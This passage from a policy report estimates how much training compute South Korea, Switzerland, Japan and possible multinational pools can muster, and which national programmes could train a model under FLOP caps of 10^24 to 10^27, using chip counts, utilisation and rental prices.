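Publicly supported teams in South Korea, Japan and Switzerland have all trained language models from scratch with more than 10^24 FLOP. The largest, Switzerland's Apertus, took 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The Korean and Swiss teams published their chip counts and training times, which suggest that a national team should expect to pay about twice the standard price for a given amount of compute. South Korea plans to buy enough chips in 2027 for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

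### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest in June 2025 to build a national AI model. It wanted the model to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry chose five teams, gives them public support and drops the weakest after each round.

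Teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated in January 2026, and the startup Motif Technologies then joined. In August the ministry cut the remaining four teams to three. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability.

| Team | Model | Index score | Result |
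|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

The ministry called Motif 3 the best model from any country outside the United States and China, but it still lost because of how the teams were scored. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user ratings for 25 (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Only 4 points separated the best and worst teams on benchmarks, while 5 separated them on user ratings, so a team could lose its whole benchmark lead by being less useful in practice. Motif objected, but the ministry kept the other three teams. Those three are therefore not the best guide to how capable a model a Korean team can train.

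The ministry supplied about 768 B200s in the first half of 2026 and promised about 1,000 for the second half. These figures are probably per team, because SK Telecom alone used 512 B200s for its second-round model and each of the two finalists is due to get 1,000 chips throughout 2027. According to CNAS, SK Telecom sourced its own chips in the first round.

### A.X K1, step by step

SK Telecom, a mobile phone company, built A.X K1 in about four months for the first round. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for each token. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to work out what the run took:

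1. SK Telecom trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens, so pre-training took 6 × 33 × 10^9 × 10^13 = 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. Training lasted about 73 days. It began on 1,024 H200s and moved to 1,536 "after several days". If the move came after a week, the run used 2.6 million chip-hours.
3. Dividing the compute by 2.6 million × 3,600 seconds gives 2.1 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip.

The token counts for the individual training stages add up to only 9.26 trillion. That total implies compute of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and a speed of 2.0 × 10^14.

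SK Telecom's chips ran at about half the speed of those in the standard run. The company had planned on 3.84 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, close to the standard figure. At that speed, 1,024 chips would have produced 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 75 days. The first configuration reached only a quarter of the planned speed because the network between servers was too slow for the way the engineers had spread the model across chips. A different layout nearly tripled the speed, and switching to 8-bit arithmetic added another 11%.

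SK Telecom used about 40% more chip-hours than it had planned and got about 20% less compute. It made up some of the lost speed only because it could get another 512 chips within days. A team with a fixed allocation on a public machine would have had to train a smaller model or finish late.

The next table shows the cost of the 2.6 million hours. The January price is an estimate based on the rise in one-year H100 contract prices that SemiAnalysis reported between October 2025 and March 2026.

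| Price used | Per chip-hour | Cost of A.X K1 |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, January 2026 | about $2.10 | $5.5 million |
| Standard price | $3.00 | $7.8 million |
| H100, advertised, November 2026 | $3.92 | $10 million |
| H200, advertised, November 2026 | $4.61 | $12 million |
| H200, "implied" price, November 2026 | $6.88 | $18 million |

SK Telecom trained the model in late 2025, when compute rental prices were near their lowest, so its actual cost was probably closer to the top of the table. At the standard speed and price, the run would have cost $4.1 million.

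A.X K1 came close to good open models of 2025 on some tests and trailed them on others. SK Telecom reports that the model scored 89.8 on AIME25, a mathematics competition, compared with 88.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1. On a test of reasoning over long documents, it scored 36.0 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 53.3. Its MMLU Pro score of 81.5 was about the same as that of India's Sarvam 105B, which was trained with little more than a third of the compute.

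### A.X K2 did better with less

SK Telecom's second-round model also uses 33 billion parameters per token but was pre-trained on only 8.2 trillion tokens, which took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), it still beat A.X K1 by more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks. SK Telecom had collected 16.2 trillion tokens, about twice as many as it had the compute to use, so it trained on the half it judged most useful and saved the hardest material for last. Developers under a fixed cap could improve their models the same way without using more FLOP.

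The run used 512 B200s for about 70 days, or 860,000 chip-hours. At $6.75 per B200-hour, equivalent to $3 for an H100, it cost $5.8 million. Each chip averaged 5.2 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, or 23% of its 16-bit peak. That is well below the standard run's 40% utilisation, even though this was the team's second attempt and used newer chips.

Part of the shortfall arises because the chips saved memory by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, which adds about a third to the number of operations. The usual formula excludes this extra work, but MIRI's draft treaty would count it, which would bring A.X K2's total to roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

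### From a contest to one large project

By autumn 2026 the government doubted its decision to divide the chips among several teams. The split had kept every training run small, and the 95% target became harder to reach as American and Chinese models improved. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the ministry asked the contestants whether to keep giving chips to rival companies or to pool everything. They answered that competing with the best models would take a pooled effort.

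The government therefore plans to put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into a separate frontier project, possibly through a special company in which the state would own shares. Private partners must match the money. About 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and 800 billion won ($600 million) would buy training data. The data budget alone is almost three times the standard price of a final run at 10^26 FLOP.

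Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University said that companies and public bodies would probably choose a frontier model over the contest's winners, which would make the contest hard to justify (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first, because frontier models will have advanced by the time the project delivers anything. Both programmes continue for now, and the ministry expects to name the contest's two finalists in February 2027 and start the frontier project in March.

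Larger figures for Korean AI spending mostly cover other things. President Lee Jae Myung proposed 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) for 2027, in addition to the 4.7 trillion (Stan 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). That money is for semiconductors, AI data centres and "physical AI" such as robots (Jun 2026, *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*). On 2 December, parliament passed a total budget of 825 trillion won, slightly more than the government had requested (The Korea Times 2026, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*). The frontier project probably survived, although lawmakers can move money between items without changing the total much.

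### What South Korea could train

**Fleet.** In 2025 the government paid three cloud companies to buy about 10,000 B200s and 3,000 H200s. Together these equal about 25,500 H100s and could perform 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days if they were all on one network. The 10,000 Vera Rubin chips would suit one large run much better. Each has about four times the H100's peak 16-bit speed, so together they could perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. At A.X K2's 23% utilisation, they would take about four months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

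**Largest single allocation.** A contestant with 1,000 B200s could perform 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at the standard speed, or 4.1 × 10^24 at the speed SK Telecom achieved. If the finalists' 2027 chips are also B200s, a team that spends the whole year on one run could reach about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP even at the lower speed.

**Budget share.** The table compares final runs at the standard price with the planned public money for the frontier project.

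| Run (FLOP) | Final run at $3 an hour | Share of 4.7 trillion won |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.8 billion won | 0.06% |
| 10^25 | 28 billion won | 0.6% |
| 10^26 | 277 billion won | 6% |

A whole programme at 10^26, with the usual fourfold allowance, would take 24%.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Switzerland trained a larger model than SK Telecom's without a national contest or a new cluster. Researchers at its two federal technology institutes, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, on Alps, a public machine with 10,752 GH200 chips. They wanted anyone to be able to inspect and reproduce the model, so they released the training code, data recipes, intermediate versions and finished parameters. They used only openly available text and removed websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawlers, even if the text had been collected before they opted out.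 The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English.

Apertus uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports 6.74 × 10^24, calculated with a more detailed method. That is more than three times the compute of A.X K1, although the Korean model has seven times as many parameters in total.

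The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours over several months, on 2,048 to 4,096 chips. Each chip therefore averaged 3.1 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second while training. The 6 million hours exclude failures, downtime, loading the model and a slow start. A faulty Nvidia driver made speeds erratic, a Linux kernel bug crashed servers, and file storage was too slow until the team moved its data to flash drives. The hardware failed so often that the engineers expected only a few hours between interruptions.

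Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that, now that the system works, repeating the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. Uninterrupted training at the speed they measured on that many chips would take only 59 days, so about a third of the time would still go to overheads.

| Run | Chip-hours | Useful FLOP per second, per H100-equivalent | Cost per 10^24 FLOP at $3 |
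|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | | 4.0 × 10^14 | $2.1 million |
| Apertus, training time only | 6 million | 3.1 × 10^14 | $2.7 million |
| Apertus, if repeated, with overheads | 8.8 million | 2.1 × 10^14 | $3.9 million |
| A.X K1 | 2.6 million | 2.1 × 10^14 | $3.9 million |
| A.X K2 | 0.86 million (B200) | 2.3 × 10^14 | $3.6 million |

Two teams with different machines and model designs thus trained at close to half the standard speed when lost time is included, well below the 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per GPU that Meta and DeepSeek reached. For a first national model, $4 million per 10^24 FLOP is a safer budget than $2.1 million. At $3 per GPU-hour, renting the hardware for the whole Apertus run would cost $18 million for training time alone, or $27 million with overheads.

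**Fleet.** All of Alps could perform 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a standard run.

**Largest single allocation.** The Apertus team's 4,096 chips could perform 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at the standard speed. The overheads the team expects would reduce this to 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The supercomputing centre supported Apertus with time on Alps, so the project's share of the machine's 94 million GPU-hours a year is a better measure of its budget than money.

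| Run (FLOP) | All of Alps, standard speed | Share of a year's hours | Share at Apertus's speed with overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.7 days | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 10^25 | 27 days | 7% | 14% |
| 10^26 | 9 months | 74% | 139% |

Switzerland could train a model with 10^25 FLOP by giving one project about seven weeks on a machine it already owns. A 10^26 FLOP run would occupy the machine for well over a year, shutting out climate scientists, physicists and every other user.

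### Japan's cloud subsidies

Japan and the UAE lead CNAS's ranking of disclosed investment by a wide margin. The most likely reason for Japan's position is a November 2024 plan in which the government promised at least ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) for AI and semiconductors by fiscal year 2030. The plan includes grants, loan guarantees and share purchases, and much of the money is for chip factories. CNAS's totals include such announced plans.

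The direct subsidies for AI computing are far smaller. In 2024 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry approved up to ¥115 billion for six companies, including Sakura Internet, SoftBank and KDDI, to install AI chips in their own data centres. At an assumed ¥155 to the dollar, that is $740 million, or about 1% of the ¥10 trillion. It would pay for about 17,000 H100s at the installed price used earlier, and the companies add their own money. They sell the computing time to customers, so the subsidy increases the supply of chips in Japan but does not give the state a cluster to train its own model.

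A second programme, GENIAC, helps model developers pay for computing. Two of the models it supported each took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Japan's National Institute of Informatics trained LLM-jp-3 172B, released in December 2024, on about 2.1 trillion tokens, using 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The company Preferred Elements trained PLaMo-100B on 2 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Both models use all their parameters for each token. The institute reported that its model outperformed GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released two years earlier.

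**Fleet.** Japan's main public AI machine, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 H200s and could perform 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in a standard run.

LLM-jp-3 172B is the best available guide to the size of the largest single allocation. Training it would have needed about 1.5 million H100-hours at the standard speed and probably took more.

The ministry's budget for fiscal 2026 includes about ¥387 billion ($2.5 billion) for Japanese foundation models, data infrastructure and AI for robots. A final training run would take 0.08% of that at 10^24 FLOP, 0.8% at 10^25 and 8% at 10^26. Like South Korea, Japan has budgeted enough for a 10^26 run, but none of its public clusters could finish one in less than 15 months.

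### The record of national models

Training from scratch is still slightly less common than building on an existing open model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) found that of 40 national model projects that had disclosed their method by January 2026, 17 started from scratch, 19 built on an open model and 4 did both. But the number of from-scratch projects has roughly doubled every year because governments fear losing access to foreign models, according to a CNAS index that Chavez co-wrote. Chavez adds that Meta and Alibaba may stop releasing their best models, which would leave governments fewer to build on.

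About two-thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and CNAS judges that all of them lag far behind the frontier. It compares them with Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Some are still useful. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model outperforms Meta's Llama Scout at that task.

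A model with few parameters can still exceed a compute cap if it trains on enough text. A model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters reaches 10^24 FLOP after 2.4 trillion tokens, and one with 30 billion reaches it after 5.6 trillion. Most developers now train on more text than that.

| Model | Country | FLOP | Under a 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 6.7 × 10^24 | Banned |
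| LLM-jp-3 172B | Japan | 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned |
| A.X K1 | South Korea | 2.0 × 10^24 | Banned |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | 1.6 × 10^24 | Banned |
| PLaMo-100B | Japan | 1.2 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Apertus 8B | Switzerland | 7.2 × 10^23 | Allowed with approval |

The UAE's K2-V2 and Falcon 180B would also break the cap, while Sarvam's models would stay just below it. All of these runs would be legal under a cap of 10^25. A final run at that level would cost about $40 million even at the lower speed of the Korean and Swiss teams, so money does not explain why the teams stopped short of it. SK Telecom designed both its models around the chips and weeks the contest allowed, and the Apertus team shared its machine with other Swiss scientists.

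## What states could train by pooling their compute

The higher the cap, the more states gain by pooling chips or money. Each of the states examined so far can afford a 10^25 FLOP run alone. At 10^26, most of them would have to close a national machine to other users for months unless they pooled, and at 10^27 nearly all of them would need partners. In December 2026, seven European countries launched a joint laboratory with a reported 100 million GPU-hours a year, enough for one 10^26 run at the standard speed.

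### Training is a cost that states can share

Training a model costs the same whether one person or a hundred million people use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. If seven governments split the cost of a 10^26 programme, including experiments and staff, each would pay about $119 million instead of $833 million. Each could then run the finished model for its own population.

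*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to propose a joint developer for "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers, data and chips, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Its 29 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, compare a partnership with buying access to foreign models, adopting open ones and backing a national company. They conclude that only a partnership could reach the frontier at a bearable cost while leaving its members in control. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes the more modest claim that middle powers acting together can keep a meaningful say over their technology.

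Members could also pool researchers and data. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That includes people who left for American companies years ago, so a joint laboratory could try to recruit all 87 but would not necessarily get them. Data is easier to share, since expert-written examples in mathematics or medicine would help every member, but somebody would still have to pay for text in each national language.

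### The gap between the G7 and the United States

The Blueprint's chip counts come from Epoch AI's list of known clusters in October 2025.

| Location | H100-equivalents | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 | 78% |
| China | 231,000 | 17% |
| G7 without the United States | 79,000 | 6% |

The last row covers Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the UK. It leaves out possible partners such as South Korea, India and Switzerland, and any cluster that Epoch AI did not know about. The American lead has grown since. By December 2025 a single OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 GB200 chips, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study. Each GB200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so those chips equal three times the G7 figure.

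Abecassis and colleagues also project what the most expensive training run and the largest cluster will cost.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projected cost of a training run starts from an estimate of $480 million for xAI's Grok 4, excluding staff, and grows 2.4-fold each year. The projected cost of a cluster starts from the hardware for Grok 3 and grows 1.9-fold each year. In a note, the authors repeat Epoch AI's warning that the method "lacks reliability or has significant limitations". They also cite a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that a run in 2026 would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, several times their own figure.

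Evidence from 2026 suggests that a frontier model can cost much less. At the standard price, the final training runs for most of that year's Claude models would have cost under $208 million each, and even the outside guess for Fable 5.0 comes to about $625 million.

The paper concludes from these costs that no single bridge power could sustain a frontier programme without something like a wartime economy. A frontier programme here means continuous research and repeated training runs, not a single model. But the projected costs rise because developers keep making larger runs, which a cap would forbid. Under a cap of 10^27, the largest legal run would cost $2.1 billion at today's rental prices, less than a third of the 2028 projection, and that cost would fall as chips improved.

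### Two proposals with the United States in charge

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading AI companies. It would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get access according to how much they contribute. Belfield estimates the cost of each generation of models, using "GPT" numbers to label generations rather than OpenAI's actual products. The last column summarises the paper's discussion of who could pay.

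| Generation | Training run (FLOP) | Cost of run | Cost of cluster | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | $10–100 million | $0.1–1 billion | Big technology companies and their partners |
| GPT-5 | 10^26 to 10^27 | $0.1–1 billion | $1–10 billion | The same |
| GPT-6 | 10^27 to 10^28 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion | The same |
| GPT-7 | 2 × 10^29 | $10–100 billion | $0.1–1 trillion | The very largest companies, by "betting the company" |
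| GPT-8 | 9 × 10^29 | $0.1–1 trillion | Over $1 trillion | Probably only states |

Belfield was too pessimistic about smaller developers. He considered the compute in the table's first row beyond the reach of academic groups, yet the Swiss team behind Apertus used a third of that amount a year later. His cost estimates for later generations assume much cheaper chips. At the standard price, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost $417 billion, at least four times his estimate.

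All the caps priced in the earlier sections fall within the first two rows or at their upper edge. The case for sharing costs is strongest for training runs from the GPT-6 generation onwards, but any of these caps would rule out nearly all of them.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a looser arrangement, a US-led network of democracies whose members would speed up permits for each other's data centres and secure supplies of chips and minerals. It would need no formal organisation and would not train a joint model. The US government already runs a supply-chain grouping of this kind, Pax Silica, which it moved to expand in June 2026 (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*).

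The study's main finding is still useful to anyone planning a joint cluster. In its financial model, opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs the owner $543 million, which is more than the owner would lose if the price of electricity doubled. That sum would pay for two final training runs at 10^26 FLOP. A public laboratory would lose less revenue than a commercial owner, but its chips would age just as fast.

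### What the pooled chips could train

A standard run on all 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 outside the United States would perform:

79,000 chips × 7.78 million seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

This requires every owner, public or private, to hand over every chip for three months. Governments would find it easier to pool the fleets they own or subsidise. The ones described in earlier sections come to about 114,500 H100-equivalents: 32,800 from India's mission, 25,500 in South Korea, 24,000 in JUPITER, 10,752 in Switzerland's Alps, 9,000 in the Abu Dhabi cloud, 6,300 in Isambard-AI and Dawn, and 6,128 in Japan's ABCI 3.0. (The two pools overlap, so their totals cannot be added.)

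| Share each member gives | G7 pool, FLOP in 90 days | Public pool, FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 25% | 6.1 × 10^25 | 8.9 × 10^25 |
| 10% | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 5% | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |

Members would probably keep most of their chips for scientists, companies and public services. If each G7 member lent a quarter of its chips, the pool would be smaller than JUPITER, which could perform 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP by itself. Germany and EuroHPC, which share control of JUPITER, could therefore train a larger model by reserving it than six countries could with such a pool.

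States could avoid this problem by building a new site together. A 100-megawatt data centre like the one in the Carnegie model could hold about 48,000 GB200s, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say a site that size is no longer large enough for frontier training, but it would provide more compute than either pool.

### Training across borders

Training one model on chips in different countries is also slower, because links between cities carry far less data than the cables inside a data centre. Belfield cites a 2022 experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites.

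| Speed | Whole G7 pool, FLOP in 90 days | Share of the pool needed for 10^26 in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One site, standard speed | 2.5 × 10^26 | 41% |
| 1.7 times slower | 1.4 × 10^26 | 69% |
| 2.3 times slower | 1.1 × 10^26 | 94% |

If the joint team also worked at about half the standard speed, as the Korean and Swiss teams did, even the whole pool would fall short of 10^26 in 90 days.

The penalty for splitting a training run across sites may now be smaller. Google DeepMind's 2023 DiLoCo method lets each site take hundreds of training steps alone before the sites combine their results. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents, and kept the chips computing more than 80% of the time. But that run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Abecassis and colleagues treat the advantage of a single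 site as marginal, which is optimistic for a run of the size they want.

A partnership can avoid most of the penalty by keeping the final run on its largest machine and running experiments, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning separately at each member's site. At the middle ratio used earlier, in which a programme takes 2.2 times the compute of its final run, more than half the compute could be spread across sites.

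Cross-border training would also complicate inspection. Belfield warns that spreading a project over several data centres makes it harder to monitor the project and to convince rivals that nothing is hidden. Under a treaty like MIRI's, inspectors would have to follow a single run in several countries at once.

### Objections to a joint project

Governments that pool their compute may take years to start if they must agree on every step. Abecassis and colleagues propose that members supervise appointed leaders and leave daily decisions to them. Belfield considers consensus, majority voting and votes weighted by money, but expects the United States to reject all three because they could lead to deadlock or leave it outvoted. The United States would make the decisions instead, and allies could object or leave.

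Europe's record supports the objection. The Blueprint counted on five gigafactories operating by 2027, but the EU didn't open its call for tenders until 30 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Belfield also concedes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

**National shares.** Each member will want jobs, contracts and a data centre in return for its money, but a project with a site in every country would lose the benefit of a large cluster. The Blueprint proposes fewer main sites than members. Countries could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their rights to use the model could depend on how much they gave, following the example of the physics laboratory CERN. This formula is reasonable but does not settle which countries get the sites.

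**Who holds the model.** Abecassis and colleagues let the founders choose whether to license the model, run it centrally or release it openly. They argue that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to cut off anyone's access. Belfield suggests either providing access centrally or sending the trained parameters to licensed organisations in each country, with monitoring to prevent copying.

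Central access would leave most members dependent on a foreign host, and they joined to escape that dependence. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and that the United States then denied them the bomb. Giving each member a copy would protect them much better but increase the risk of theft. At 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP that risk hardly matters, because anyone can already download models trained with more compute, such as Llama 3.1 405B. Theft would matter more at 10^27 FLOP.

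A partnership without the United States would still depend on American chips. The Blueprint acknowledges this in its notes, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider American technology and money indispensable. Belfield thinks allies could combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making with Canadian and Nordic energy, but calls this a second-best option, partly because the Asian members rely on American military protection.

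### Partnerships formed by December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. It will combine public computing capacity and private investment in one research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory will be non-profit, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle*, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding exceeds €1 billion and that operations will start in the second quarter of 2027.

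The figure for computing time, 100 million GPU-hours a year, is less certain. It comes from Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from another news site's article and published without human review. If the figure is right and the chips are as fast as H100s:

1. The laboratory would have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running constantly, nearly half of JUPITER.
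2. They could perform 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, or 3.6 × 10^25 in 90 days.
3. A run at 10^26 would take 69% of a year's hours at the standard speed. At the speed of the Korean and Swiss teams it would take about 130 million hours, more than the laboratory gets in a year.

At $3 an hour, the computing time would be worth $300 million a year, more than the private partners' average contribution. EFAI is the closest thing yet to the partnership the Blueprint proposed, but it may never attempt a run that large. Le Fil IA describes EFAI's purpose as studying new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, and that work usually takes many smaller experiments.

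Other joint ventures share money or infrastructure without planning a common model. Nineteen EU countries are backing an industrial AI project worth over €10 billion (Krempl, 2026, *Europe's billion-euro offensive*). Telecompaper's *Cohere teams up with Humain to deliver sovereign AI in Middle East* describes a deal between two companies, supported by the Canadian and Saudi governments. By the end of 2027, HUMAIN will provide infrastructure for future frontier models from Cohere, a Canadian developer.

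### When a pool is worth the trouble

The next table splits the cost of a whole programme equally among seven members, taking that cost as four times the cost of the final run. The training time is for a final run that uses the whole G7 pool at the standard speed, with no slowdown from distance.

| Cap (FLOP) | Whole programme | Cost per member | Time on the G7 pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $8 million | $1.2 million | 9 hours |
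| 10^25 | $83 million | $12 million | 4 days |
| 10^26 | $833 million | $119 million | 5 weeks |
| 10^27 | $8.3 billion | $1.2 billion | 12 months |

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, negotiating a partnership could easily cost more than the training run. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, Switzerland and the UK could each finish a run in under two months on a machine they already own, so pooling would mainly help countries with smaller programmes. Larger states might still share data and experiments.

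A 10^26 FLOP training run would occupy all of JUPITER, Alps or Isambard-AI for four to 17 months. Partners could shorten that to three months by paying for a shared cluster of about 32,000 H100-equivalents. South Korea and the Gulf states need partners less, because each expects to have enough chips of its own from 2027.

A 10^27 FLOP run is too large for the existing machines, even if every member gives up all its chips for most of a year. To finish in 90 days, the members would need about 321,500 H100-equivalents at one site. At the installed price used earlier, that cluster would cost $13.8 billion, or about $2 billion for each of seven members. They could reuse it for later models, but they would have to agree on a location, order the chips and secure the power before training.

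## Deciding when a capped run is within reach

In 2026 all eight programmes could train a model under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Most also have the money and chips for 10^25, but only India and Switzerland have given one team enough of them. None has a cluster that could finish a 10^26 run in 90 days, though South Korea and Saudi Arabia plan to have one in 2027. A state with $20 million to spend would have to wait about six years to afford a final run at 10^26, even if computing gets cheaper as fast as new chips have recently improved.

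### Money, chips and a share for one team

A capped run is within reach if the state passes three tests:

- **Money:** one year's appropriated budget covers the whole programme, at four times the cost of the final run.
- **Chips:** enough chips are working on one network, and the state can hold them for 90 days.
- **Share:** the state would give one team that many chips for that long.

Each of the three tests sets a limit in FLOP, and the lowest limit is the largest run the state can do. At the standard price, a programme costs $8.3 million for every 10^24 FLOP in its final run, so India's ₹1,000 crore ($111 million) for 2026–27 would cover a final run of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. For the share test, the best evidence is the most compute that one team has already had.

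| Programme | Money | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| European Union | 5.4 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| United Kingdom | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| UAE | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.4 × 10^27 | Not published | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| South Korea | 4.2 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| Japan | 3.0 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
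| Switzerland | 6.2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The money column is the least reliable. India's figure is a one-year appropriation for AI, and Japan's is a one-year budget that also pays for data infrastructure and robots. The British and EU figures are averages of multi-year plans, and the EU's money will not buy any computing until a gigafactory opens. Saudi Arabia's is a fifth of what HUMAIN hopes to spend, mostly on data centres for other companies. Switzerland provides machine time instead of money, so its figure is a year of the Alps supercomputer divided by 2.2, the usual allowance for experiments.

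For India, the chip and share figures both come from the 4,096 H100s that Sarvam reportedly received. South Korea's 10,000 or so B200s belong to three companies, so at least one must have about 3,300. The chip figure assumes those 3,300 are on one network. For the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Japan, the share column gives the compute used to train a finished model, because no published award is larger.

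The next table compares these limits with the four caps and names the tests that each programme fails.

| Programme | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Within reach | Within reach | All three | All three |
| European Union | Within reach | Share | All three | All three |
| United Kingdom | Within reach | Share | All three | All three |
| UAE | Within reach | Share | Chips, share | All three |
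| Saudi Arabia | Within reach | Share (chips unknown) | Chips, share | Chips, share |
| South Korea | Within reach | Share | Chips, share | All three |
| Japan | Within reach | Share | Chips, share | All three |
| Switzerland | Within reach | Within reach | All three | All three |

The EU only just passes at 10^24, and a Grand Challenge winner that also needed its hours for experiments would fall short.

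Half the programmes could afford a 10^26 FLOP run, but none has enough chips for one. South Korea is most likely to pass all three tests first, because its government wants to give all its planned Vera Rubin chips to one project. HUMAIN's planned cloud would be slightly larger, but HUMAIN would have to divert it from paying customers.

### Why a state cannot simply rent the missing chips

The world has plenty of chips for a run at 10^26. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A 10^26 run needs the equivalent of 32,150 H100s, or 1.6% of that quarter's shipments.

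Holding them for 90 days is much harder. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some smaller AI companies were signing contracts of more than four years and paying over 20% in advance. A state that wanted a large cluster for only three months would have to compete with them.

### Which assumptions change the verdict

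The standard run is based on an assumed price, utilisation and programme multiplier, any of which could be wrong. The next table shows which programmes still pass when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Assumption | Programmes that pass at 10^24 | At 10^25 | At 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All eight | India, Switzerland | None |
| Price of $1.70 or $3.92 instead of $3 | All eight | India, Switzerland | None |
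| Programme costs twice the final run | All eight | India, Switzerland | None |
| Programme costs eight times the final run | All eight | Switzerland | None |
| Utilisation of 50% instead of 40% | All eight | India, Switzerland | None |
| Utilisation of 20% | All except the EU | None | None |
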